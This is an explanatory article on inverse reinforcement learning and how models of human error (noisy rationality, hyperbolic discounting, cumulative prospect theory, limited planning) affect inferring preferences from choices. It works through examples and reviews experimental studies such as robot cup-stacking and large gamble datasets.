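# Modelling suboptimal human decisions in inverse reinforcement learning: distorted rewards and limited computation

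## How preferences are inferred from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a numerical score over situations and actions, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total reward. Writing a reward by hand is hard. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the examples of a robot arm that should grasp objects safely and a language model that should always speak politely. A system can usually maximise a hand-written reward for such tasks in a way its designer never intended. With IRL, the designer provides demonstrations and the algorithm infers the reward from them. Other researchers want the reward for its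 own sake, as a description of what an animal, a driver or a customer wants.

People do not always do what is best for them. They procrastinate, misjudge risks and choose before they have thought things through. An observer who assumes that every choice reflects a preference will get the preferences wrong, so every IRL method needs a human model, which is an assumed rule that turns a reward into a probability for each action. In one family of human models, people choose poorly because they act on a distorted picture of the rewards and probabilities. In another, they value outcomes correctly but stop computing too early.

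### A route home as a decision problem

Suppose a woman cycling home from work comes to a fork. The direct road takes her home in two blocks. The other road takes three, the last two beside a river. Each place she can be is a state, and each turn she can take is an action. The reward assigns a number to each step, say −1 for every block she rides and +10 for arriving. A policy is a rule that specifies what she does in every state. If chance plays a part, for example because a level crossing may be closed, transition probabilities describe how likely each next state is. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process.

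Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, and the value of a course of action is the discounted sum (or its average, where chance is involved):

$$V = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the direct road is worth −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 and the river road is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58, so anyone who maximises value under this reward takes the direct road home.

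She takes the river road, perhaps because she likes the river. If each block beside it is worth +1 to her instead of −1, the detour is worth 8.0 and she has chosen well. But she may dislike all blocks equally and have made a mistake.

An observer who only wants to copy a cyclist's route doesn't need to infer her preferences. Copying, or imitation learning, works when data are abundant and new situations resemble the recorded ones, according to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). But if the city closes the river path, her past turns are little help in finding her a new route, while knowing why she rode there is still useful.

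### Rewards as hypotheses

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the candidate rewards as competing hypotheses and the person's actions as evidence about them. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(R) \times P(\text{actions} \mid R)$$

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of reward R after the observer has seen the actions. P(R) is the prior, the probability the observer gave R beforehand. A flat prior suits an observer who knows nothing, and a prior concentrated near zero suits a task in which most states hardly matter. The last factor is the probability that a person with reward R would have acted this way, which comes from the human model. The result is a distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution because behaviour rarely singles out one reward. In an example with four states,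 they find at least three quite different rewards that explain the same policy.

The inference depends on two assumptions about the person. The first is that she is trying to maximise her total reward, not trying things out to see what happens. The second is that her policy stays the same over time, which lets the observer multiply the probabilities of her separate actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that later work on uncertain and suboptimal people still holds the human policy fixed, so it does not cover a person who is learning as she goes.

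If the observer gives the two explanations of the detour equal prior probability and assumes that the cyclist plans perfectly, the detour makes the observer certain that the cyclist likes the river. A perfect planner who dislikes all blocks alike never takes the river road, so the probability of that explanation drops to zero. The observer would be just as certain if the cyclist had turned onto the river road absent-mindedly. A longer record with a few slips in it may not be optimal under any of the candidate rewards, in which case they all have zero probability and the observer cannot infer the cyclist's preferences.

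### Noisy rationality

The usual repair is to let the person err at random, and to err less often when the error would cost more. This is noisy rationality, also called the Boltzmann model after the formula's origin in physics. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, then

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta Q(s,a')}}$$

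where the sum runs over all the available actions. The number θ is the rationality coefficient. Take two actions with values 2 and 1 and set θ to 1. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. At θ = 3 the better action gets 0.95. At zero the values drop out of the formula and the person picks uniformly at random, and as θ goes to infinity she always picks the best action, so perfect planning is the limiting case.

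In the formula, θ and the reward appear only as a product. Values of 20 and 10 with a coefficient of 0.1 also give choice probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether someone cares a lot but chooses carelessly or cares little but chooses carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general result that a demonstrator who is noisier than the observer assumes looks the same as one with proportionally smaller rewards. This does little harm if the observer only wants to know which option is best, because shrinking all the rewards by the same factor does not change their order.

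The formula is also limited in what it can express, because for any positive θ it makes the best action the most probable one. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, point out that when a robot uses this model to predict a human partner who favours the worse option, the closest it can get is to predict random choices. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and sees someone choose the worse option most of the time has to conclude that it was the better option for that person.

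Kwon and colleagues attribute the noise to limited time and computing resources, which is the common interpretation. However, the formula does not model the person's computation. It describes someone who knows the exact value of every action and errs only when choosing. A person who has run out of time to plan may not know those values, and the cyclist example shows how much this difference matters. The table gives the probability that the cyclist takes the detour under each reward and the posterior probability that she likes the river, assuming even prior odds and θ = 1 for the three noisy planners.

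| Assumed human model | Detour if all blocks are alike to her | Detour if she likes the river | Posterior that she likes the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy, plans all the way home | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Noisy, counts only the next two blocks | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Noisy, counts only the next block | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A hurried cyclist who considers only the next two blocks does not see that the direct road gets her home sooner. If she has no preference between blocks, the direct road and the detour look equal, and she is equally likely to take either. If she considers only the next block, the roads look equal whether or not she likes rivers, so the observer learns nothing from her choice. All four rows have the same turn and the same candidate rewards.

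### From optimal experts to systematic mistakes

In the first machine-learning treatment of IRL, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour and described all the rewards that would make a given policy optimal. This set is large, a problem they called degeneracy, and even includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. They proposed picking a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, which linear programming can find efficiently. Ramachandran and Amir later showed that when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, this method gives the single most probable reward under one particular prior.

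Ramachandran and Amir also tested their Bayesian method on imperfect behaviour, but only in simulation. They generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and ran two kinds of artificial agent on them. One had learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the optimal policy. The other planned a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the task lasted. For both agents, the method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's did. The second agent is an early case of truncated planning in an IRL experiment, but the method used a Boltzmann model of the human throughout, and the planning fell only slightly short. The result is therefore some evidence that the method works under mild mismatches between model and behaviour, but little evidence about severe ones.

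A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled noise in the choice of whole routes rather than single actions. Many distributions over routes are consistent with an observer's records, and they chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those the records require. In this distribution, a route's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action Boltzmann model splits the probability evenly at the first fork and again at the second, so the separate route gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. The choice of noise model therefore affects which preferences are inferred. If the observed split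 is 50, 25 and 25 percent, an observer using the maximum-entropy model will infer a preference for the separate route that an observer using the Boltzmann model would not.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the idea on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. For trips held back from training, the route their model thought most likely shared on average 78.8 percent of its distance with the one the driver took, against 77.3 percent for the action-by-action model and 72.4 percent for a model that predicted the fastest route. The advantage over the action-by-action model is statistically significant but small. The test measured how well the models predicted routes, and nobody had an independent record of what the drivers wanted. Skalse and Abate count perfect optimality, Boltzmann choice and a version of the maximum-entropy idea as the three standard human models in IRL,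 and observe that all three essentially assume noisy optimality.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman argued that people make systematic errors, not just random ones. Their example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values. They therefore built two kinds of systematic error into their model of the human: false beliefs about the state of the world, and time inconsistency, where a person makes plans and then abandons them.

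Hyperbolic discounting models time inconsistency by multiplying a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd) for some constant k. Someone who discounts this way may take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. On day 30, that second preference reverses. The ordinary discount factor γ never produces this reversal, because it shrinks rewards by the same proportion for each day of delay.

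Evans and colleagues give the example of a walk to lunch. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. A simple preference for either place does not explain her route. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted donuts, there was an identical shop nearer to where she started. Her route makes sense if she preferred the café at a distance and did not foresee that she would choose the donuts once she was near them. Evans and colleagues call such a person naive. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her own weakness, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. From Alice's path alone, the model infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. In the naive case, it also infers that she values the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to have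 resisted them.

The model then received three episodes in which the same person chose the donut shop twice and the café once, taking the long route to the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she prefers the donut shop and treated the café visit as noise. The 0.59 depends partly on the prior, and would be higher if the prior gave less probability to very noisy choices.

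To check whether such inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too. Of 50 subjects who saw the three episodes, 54 percent judged that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their margin of seven points either way includes an even split. Stronger evidence comes from a separate group of 120 who had already seen signs that the walker liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two walks. When subjects knew nothing about the walker's tastes or information, they preferred other explanations, for example that Beth had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, and the model's three leading explanations matched theirs. These results show agreement between the model and human judges about invented characters in a small grid world, but not whether the method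 recovers real people's preferences. Evans and colleagues named richer settings and a better standard than human judgement as the next steps.

### Where a model can put the mistake

If all blocks really are alike to the cyclist, a model of human decisions can attribute her mistake to any of four sources.

When a person turns left although the direct road straight ahead would suit her better, the error can have several sources. It can be random noise, if she meant to go straight but drifted left and probably won't tomorrow. It can be distorted evaluation, if she considered both routes in full but treated a one-in-a-hundred chance that the level crossing on the direct road was shut as if it were one in ten. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people act on transformed rewards and probabilities, and hyperbolic discounting both describe distorted evaluation. The error can also come from a false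 belief, if she thinks the direct road is closed when it is open, or from unfinished computation, if she never planned past the second block.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) lists existing IRL methods for four kinds of imperfect decision-maker: people who make occasional random errors, people who are sensitive to risk or discount hyperbolically, people with a wrong idea of how their actions affect the world, and short-sighted planners. Evans and his co-authors had also worked on limited planning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, their follow-up paper in the autumn of 2015 added greedy and myopic agents, and agents that plan approximately by running random simulations. An observer can also try to infer a person's inference budget, which is how much computation the person spends before acting.

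Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, write that standard IRL still assumes that people add up rewards over the entire future. They built a model of human decisions in which the depth of foresight varies with the situation, and tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The share of held-out actions predicted correctly rose from 0.549 to 0.647 in the first task and from 0.629 to 0.718 in the second. The inferred reward was still consistent with the one the standard method found, so in this case the better model of planning improved prediction more than it improved the account of what people wanted.

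The four places can overlap. Naive Alice's hyperbolic discounting distorts how she evaluates her options, and she also holds a false belief about what she will do when she reaches the shop. A sound decision can also look like a poor one if the records lack something the decision-maker could see, as may often be the case with hospital data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. The cyclist, for example, may have read a sign announcing roadworks that the observer's map does not show.

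If a navigation app concludes that a woman takes the river route home because she likes the river, it will send her that way every evening. But if she chose it because she miscounted the blocks or overestimated the risk at a crossing, she would be better off taking the direct road. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* warns that committing to one model of suboptimality is a big assumption, and that the results can be arbitrarily bad when it is false.

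From here on, we consider distorted evaluation and unfinished computation. Either can lead a person who has all the facts right to pick the worse option repeatedly, and an observer who allows only for random noise will conclude that she wants it.

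## Cumulative prospect theory: choices made on distorted rewards and probabilities

Given a choice between 100 dollars for certain and an 80 percent chance of 130 dollars, people tend to take the 100, even though the gamble pays 104 dollars on average. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) explains this by proposing that people consider every outcome and probability but act on distorted versions of both. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) presented CPT in *Advances in Prospect Theory* as a revision of their 1979 prospect theory. It covers one-shot choices, in which a person picks one of a few gambles, each a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

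### Gains, losses and the reference point

Economists had long described such choices with expected utility theory. In its standard form, a person judges each outcome by the total wealth it leaves her with, and then averages these judgements in proportion to the probabilities. In CPT she judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is an outcome she regards as neutral. A value function v converts the true size of a gain or loss x into the size on which she acts:

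$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

"Value" here means the subjective worth of a single outcome, not the long-run value Q of an action.

The exponents α and β lie between 0 and 1, so people are less sensitive to differences far from the reference point. With α at 0.88, the first 100 dollars of a gain are worth 57.5 and the next 100 only 48.4, which makes people cautious about gains. The same curvature makes them willing to gamble over losses, because the second 100 dollars lost hurt less than the first. A coin toss between losing 200 dollars and losing nothing then looks better than losing 100 for certain. The coefficient λ expresses loss aversion. With λ at 2.25, losing 100 dollars counts as −129.5, more than twice as much as winning the same sum.

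The formula does not specify where the reference point is. Tversky and Kahneman divided a choice into a framing phase, in which the person decides what counts as a gain or a loss, and a valuation phase, in which she applies the functions. They gave formulas for valuation and acknowledged that nobody had a formal theory of framing.

### From probabilities to decision weights

People who follow CPT also replace probabilities with decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman use one weighting function for gains and another for losses:

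$$w^{+}(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}} \qquad w^{-}(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

This γ is unrelated to the discount factor. At γ = 1, the function leaves the probability unchanged. At γ = 0.61, a 1 percent chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.055, a 5 percent chance 0.13, a 50 percent chance 0.42 and a 95 percent chance 0.79. The weight equals the probability at about 34 percent.

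This shape reflects the same idea as the value function's, that people react more strongly to changes near a reference point. For probabilities, the reference points are impossibility and certainty. Raising the chance of winning from 90 to 100 percent adds 0.29 to the weight, while raising it from 30 to 40 percent adds only 0.05.

Tversky and Kahneman showed that a curved value function alone cannot explain people's choices. They asked 156 money managers to choose between payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, one option paid 25,000 dollars whatever happened. The other paid 75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and 25,000 otherwise. The certain payoff was chosen by 68 percent. The second problem was identical except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points. This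 change removes the same payoff from both options in the same circumstances, so it should not affect the choice of anyone who weights outcomes by their probabilities, however they value money. Yet 77 percent now preferred the chance of 75,000. Probability weighting explains the switch because a small added risk of getting nothing matters more when the payoff would otherwise be certain than when that risk is already large.

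### Why the weights are cumulative

In the 1979 theory, people weighted each outcome's probability separately. This fails for gambles with many outcomes. Suppose a ticket pays 90, 91, 92 and so on up to 99 dollars, each with a 10 percent chance. With γ at 0.61, each chance gets a weight of 0.186, so the weights add up to 1.86. The ticket's value is then about 102, compared with 57.5 for a certain 100 dollars, even though the ticket always pays less than 100 dollars. Preferring the ticket would violate stochastic dominance, the principle that a person should not choose a gamble when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some.

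Kahneman and Tversky had dealt with obvious cases by assuming that people discard such options before they evaluate anything. In the 1992 version they no longer needed this assumption, because they adopted an idea from the economists Quiggin and Schmeidler and applied the weighting function to cumulative probabilities. For a gain,

$$\pi_i = w^{+}(\text{chance of } x_i \text{ or better}) - w^{+}(\text{chance of strictly better than } x_i)$$

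and for a loss, with the order reversed,

$$\pi_i = w^{-}(\text{chance of } x_i \text{ or worse}) - w^{-}(\text{chance of strictly worse than } x_i)$$

The value of the whole gamble is the sum of the weighted values:

$$V = \sum_i \pi_i \, v(x_i)$$

The ticket's ten weights now add up to one, so its value lies between that of 90 dollars and that of 99 dollars, below that of the certain 100 dollars.

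Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the calculation with a die roll. The player wins the number rolled in dollars if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. The table shows the calculation with their median parameters.

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 0.167 | 0.239 | 4.84 |
| +4 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 3.39 |
| +2 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 1.84 |
| −1 | 0.167 | 0.105 | −2.25 |
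| −3 | 0.167 | 0.119 | −5.92 |
| −5 | 0.167 | 0.231 | −9.27 |

All six outcomes are equally likely, but the largest win and the largest loss get much more weight than the others. The expected gain is 50 cents a roll, but the prospect value is −1.44, so the theory predicts that people will refuse to play. The weights add up to 0.87 rather than one because gains and losses have separate weighting functions. They add up to one only when all outcomes lie on the same side of the reference point.

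People sometimes pick a dominated gamble when the problem's wording hides the dominance. Tversky and Kahneman note that the original prospect theory could account for this mistake, but the cumulative version cannot.

### Where the standard parameters come from

The usual parameter values come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In three one-hour sessions, they compared gambles with lists of certain amounts on a computer. The amount at which a student switched from the gamble to the certain amount gave the gamble's cash equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman tested 28 gambles with gains and 28 with losses this way, and added eight problems, most of which mixed gains and losses. They then fitted the formulas to each student separately. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the median weighting parameters were 0.61 for gains (γ) and 0.69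 for losses (δ).

The next table compares four of the median cash equivalents with those the formulas give at the median parameters.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median cash equivalent | Cash equivalent from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| 95% chance of winning 100 | 95 | 78 | 77 |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | −5 | −8 | −8 |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | −95 | −84 | −83 |

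People overpay for a small chance of winning and for protection against a small chance of losing. They undervalue a probable gain, and they would rather risk a probable loss than accept a certain loss slightly smaller than the gamble's expected loss. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts.

The parameter estimates are less reliable than the qualitative pattern. When students valued the same gamble again in a later session, their answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. The formulas also fit less well for gambles that combine gains and losses. The median student wanted an even chance of winning 202 dollars to accept an even chance of losing 100, but the median parameters imply 274. Tversky and Kahneman called estimating such a complex model problematic and relied mainly on the qualitative results. They suspected that the weights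 also depend on the number and spacing of a gamble's outcomes.

Small stakes do not seem to explain the results. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, the students still priced a 5 percent chance of a prize at about three times its expected value.

### Two gambles worked through

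At the median parameters, a certain 100 dollars has a prospect value of 57.5. For an 80 percent chance of 130 dollars, the value function turns 130 into 72.5 and the weighting function turns 0.8 into 0.607. Their product is only 44.0, so the theory predicts the safe choice. Most of the preference for the safe choice comes from the weighting. With the curved value function but undistorted probabilities, the gamble would be worth 58.0, slightly more than the certain 100 dollars.

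The same parameters that predicted caution in the first case predict the gamble when the choice is between a certain 20 points and a 20 percent chance of 105. The gamble is again slightly better on average, at 21 points. The certain 20 has a prospect value of 14.0. The value function turns 105 into 60.1 and the weighting function turns 0.2 into 0.261, which gives the gamble a prospect value of 15.7. The prediction changes because people who follow the theory overweight a 20 percent chance and underweight an 80 percent one.

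A person who takes the 20 points anyway may still fit the theory with other parameters. If the weighting stays at its 1992 median, her α must be below about 0.81. If α stays at 0.88, her γ must be above about 0.85, which means she weights probabilities more accurately than the median student did. Or she may have a different reference point. If she thinks of the certain 20 points as already hers, the gamble is a 20 percent chance of gaining 85 and an 80 percent chance of losing 20. Loss aversion then gives the gamble a prospect value of −8.0, so she keeps the 20 points even with all the median parameters. An observer cannot tell from one choice which of these explanations is right.

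### The limit of noisy rationality

An observer who knows the rewards and assumes noisy rationality has no such freedom. Suppose the true expected rewards of two options differ by Δ, which is zero or more. The Boltzmann formula then gives the worse option a probability of

$$P(\text{worse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta\Delta}}$$

Since θ cannot be negative, this probability is at most one half. In the first gamble Δ is 4, so the safe choice has a probability of 0.40 at θ = 0.1 and 0.02 at θ = 1. If three quarters of people take the safe money, the model fits best at θ = 0.

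CPT gives each gamble a value but doesn't give the probability that a person will choose it. To model human choices, Kwon and colleagues put the prospect value into the Boltzmann formula in place of the true expected reward. They also divide the decision weights by their sum so that they add up to one. This changes the weights only when a gamble mixes gains and losses. With θ = 0.1 and the median parameters, the safe choice in the first gamble now has a probability of 0.79.

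### Drivers at a yellow light

Kwon and colleagues wanted robots to predict the actions of people who take or avoid risks. In their first study, 30 people recruited on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined returning a rental car as a traffic light ahead turned yellow. They could accelerate and pay a $500 ticket if the light turned red, or stop and pay a fine for returning the car late. An autonomous car waiting to turn left across their path would need to predict their choice.

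The light turned red either 95 percent of the time, which made stopping the better choice, or 5 percent of the time, which made accelerating better. Drivers had eight seconds for some decisions and unlimited time for others. They received either no information about the odds, the exact percentage, or a record showing that the light had turned red for 19 of 380 earlier cars. Most drivers stopped in every condition, even when accelerating was better. In control questions where one option was far better, they chose it 93 percent of the time, so they were not simply careless.

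Kwon and colleagues fitted both human models to these choices and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted and observed shares of people who stopped. The average log divergence was −5.7 for the CPT model and −3.3 for noisy rationality, where lower values mean a closer match. If these are natural logarithms, the CPT model's typical divergence was about eleven times smaller. Its advantage came from the decisions with a 5 percent risk, where drivers in the fitted CPT model overestimated both the chance of a red light and the penalty for running it. At 95 percent, the two models did not differ significantly.

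This result is weaker evidence for prospect theory than it appears. Noisy rationality was bound to fail wherever most people chose the worse option. The CPT model has five more parameters, and in each condition it had to match only one share, which had already been used to fit the model. Kwon and colleagues also simulated reckless drivers who accelerated even though the light nearly always turned red. The CPT model matched them as well, which Kwon and colleagues take as a sign that it can handle aggressive drivers. But because the model can match caution and recklessness equally well, it does not predict which of the two a new group of drivers will show.

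### Stacking cups with a robot

The second task used the point values from the gamble above. A person and a robot arm stacked cups together, and the person could aim for either of two towers. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable one took less effort and earned 105 points, but collapsed 80 percent of the time.

In an online study, 50 participants learned the odds from videos. All five videos of the stable tower showed a success, and one of the five videos of the unstable tower did. A large majority chose the stable tower. The CPT model matched these choices more closely than noisy rationality did, with a log divergence of −8.7 compared with −1.3. The 1992 median parameters predict the unstable tower, so the CPT model could match the choices only because Kwon and colleagues fitted its parameters to them.

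Choosing the stable tower can also be explained without any distortion. The unstable tower is the better choice only if its chance of standing is above 19 percent. A participant who saw it stand once in five attempts and guessed that the true rate was slightly lower would be right to build the stable tower. She would be weighting the probability correctly, even though her estimate of it was mistaken.

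In the laboratory, ten members of the Stanford community built towers with the robot itself. After ten practice rounds, they built one tower with a robot that assumed noisy rationality and one with a robot that used the CPT model. They built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. The noisy-rationality robot predicted the other tower, so it often reached for a cup the person wanted and had to plan again. With the CPT robot, people finished significantly faster and the robot's hand travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues report the shorter distance as significant too, but their test statistic (t = 2.24 for ten people) falls just short of the usual 5 percent threshold in a two-sided test. Participants felt that they worked more efficiently with the CPT robot, but their preference for working with it was only marginal.

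The laboratory study shows that predicting people's choices better can make a robot more useful, whatever the reasons for those choices. A robot that had only counted how often people built each tower would have made the same prediction. The study was small, with ten participants and one task.

### A test on choices the model had not seen

Kwon and colleagues also ran a maze game with 17 players, fitting the models on one maze and testing them on another. Players could see the rewards in two versions of the maze, one with a probability of 95 percent and the other 5 percent, but did not know which version they were in. The CPT model explained the moves in the second maze significantly better than noisy rationality did.

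Two decisions in the test maze allow a separate check against the 1992 medians. Twelve of the 17 players gave up a certain 2 points for a 5 percent chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. At the medians, the certain points have a prospect value of 1.8 and the gamble 2.2, so the theory predicts this choice. Fifteen players accepted about 0.9 points instead of a route that offered 1.6 with a 5 percent risk of losing 10. The theory predicts this choice too, because the risky route has a negative prospect value at the medians. Most players therefore gambled on a small chance of a large gain but avoided a small chance of a large loss, as CPT predicts. However, they had only two minutes a game, which Kwon and colleagues say pushed them towards rough calculation, so limited computation may also have affected their choices.

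Kwon and colleagues name three limitations of their approach. The extra parameters can overfit when data are scarce. The robot has to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces, whereas an IRL observer does not know the rewards. And apart from the maze, every test involved a single decision.

### Tests on thousands of people and problems

Much larger studies have since tested prospect theory on people's choices between monetary gambles. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the original 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. In the combined data, 15 of the 17 problems produced a clear preference, always for the option most people had preferred in 1979. One of the other two had produced no clear preference in 1979 either, so 16 of the 17 results replicated. The original argument was based on 13 contrasts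 between pairs of problems, and 12 of these replicated. Most effects were smaller than in the original. The least reliable was the reflection effect, in which people switch between avoiding and seeking risk when gains become losses. In the weakest contrast that tested it, the effect appeared in only 16 percent of the countries.

Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory can account for 91 percent of people's pairs of choices, against about 44 percent for expected utility theory. The 91 percent figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because each pair allows four combinations of answers and the theory rules out only one, so someone who answered at random would conform about three quarters of the time. The replication confirmed the choice patterns behind the theory but did not test the 1992 formulas or parameters.

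*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on how well models predict new choices. The researchers collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They used neural networks to find the best value and weighting functions that each theory allows, rather than relying only on standard formulas, and tested the results on pairs not used in training. The table shows how often each model predicted the gamble most people preferred.

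| Model | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility: learned value function, true probabilities | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory: learned value and weighting functions | 82.33% |
| Mixture that selects functions according to the pair of gambles | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network that sees both gambles | 84.81% |

Probability weighting improved a model that already allowed a curved value function by less than one percentage point. The network also learned much weaker overweighting of small probabilities than studies of prospect theory usually find, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to their wider range of problems. Cumulative prospect theory did better than the simpler version on small amounts of data, which they think explains its popularity, but slightly worse on the full dataset. Still, none of the 21 other published theories they tried did better than prospect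 theory.

The larger improvement came from dropping an assumption that CPT shares with expected utility theory, that a person values each gamble without regard to the alternative. The mixture model has two value functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that shows loss aversion. It also has two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that overweights small ones. People use one function of each kind, or a blend, depending on both gambles and especially on their best and worst outcomes. If this is right, the distortions that an observer infers from one set of choices may not apply to another, even for the same person.

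The most recent large test supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, November 2025), Plonsky, Apel and colleagues gave a machine-learning algorithm features derived from BEAST rather than prospect theory. In BEAST, people combine a gamble's expected value with the results of several kinds of mental simulation. The combined model won an open competition in predicting choices and outperformed deep neural networks on large datasets, so psychological theory still helps prediction when data are plentiful.

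Another recent result is weaker evidence for prospect theory than it looks. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained language models to reason about choices from Peterson and colleagues' dataset, then counted the psychological mechanisms that appeared in the reasoning. Prospect theory appeared in the reasoning for 113 problems and utility theory for 23. But prospect theory is among the best-known theories of risky choice, so the count may reflect how often people write about it rather than how well it explains the choices.

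Researchers who still fit prospect theory have become more careful about how they interpret its parameters. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of risky choices by different language models, uses an extended version of the theory but treats the estimates as a compact summary of behaviour, not as the mechanism behind it. The paper cites the continuing debate over how well the theory describes human choice. An IRL observer needs more than a summary, because she uses the parameters to infer a person's rewards from their choices.

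## Recovering a reward that the person sees distorted

Suppose a person values each outcome at f(r), where r is its true reward and f is a reward distortion, and picks the option with the highest expected value of f(r). Because her choices depend on r only through f(r), an observer with unlimited records of them could learn u = f(r), apart from its scale and zero point, but could not separate f from r. For example, if u is the square root of a sum of money, her true reward could be proportional to the sum and distorted by a square root, or it could be the square root itself, seen without distortion.

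u is enough to predict her choices, but a system that chooses for her may need to separate her reward from the distortion. For example, she takes a certain 100 dollars over an 80 percent chance of 130. She may weigh chances exactly and have a reward for x dollars equal to x to a power below 0.85, in which case an assistant should keep the 100 dollars for her. Or her reward may be proportional to money and she may give the 80 percent chance a weight below 0.77. In that case, an assistant that treats the weighting as a mistake should take the gamble.

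### What further choices can separate

Varying the odds distinguishes probability weighting from a curved reward. If both chances in the example are divided by four, she chooses between a 25 percent chance of 100 dollars and a 20 percent chance of 130. If she uses exact probabilities, both expected rewards are also divided by four, so her preference stays the same however she values money. CPT predicts that she will switch to the 130 dollars because the 100 dollars is no longer certain. Kahneman and Tversky found this pattern in 1979 with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000. When the smaller prize was certain and the larger had an 80 percent chance, 80 percent of respondents chose the smaller prize. When the chances were 25 and 20 percent, 65 percent chose the larger prize.

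An observer can detect loss aversion by shifting the reference point while keeping the final outcomes fixed. Suppose a woman receives 100 dollars and can then toss a coin to win 200 more or lose the 100. In another version, she receives nothing in advance and chooses between a certain 100 and a coin toss for 300 or nothing. Both versions offer the same final sums at the same odds, so she makes the same choice in both if she cares only about the final sum. If she treats the advance payment as already hers, only the first version exposes her to a loss.

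The table compares two people. One has a curved reward, equal to the total she receives raised to the power 0.8, and the other follows CPT at the median parameters.

| Choice | Curved reward, exact probabilities | CPT, median parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain, or 80% chance of 130 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% chance of 100, or 20% chance of 130 | 100 | 130 |
| Keep 100 already received, or toss for +200 or −100 | Toss | Keep |
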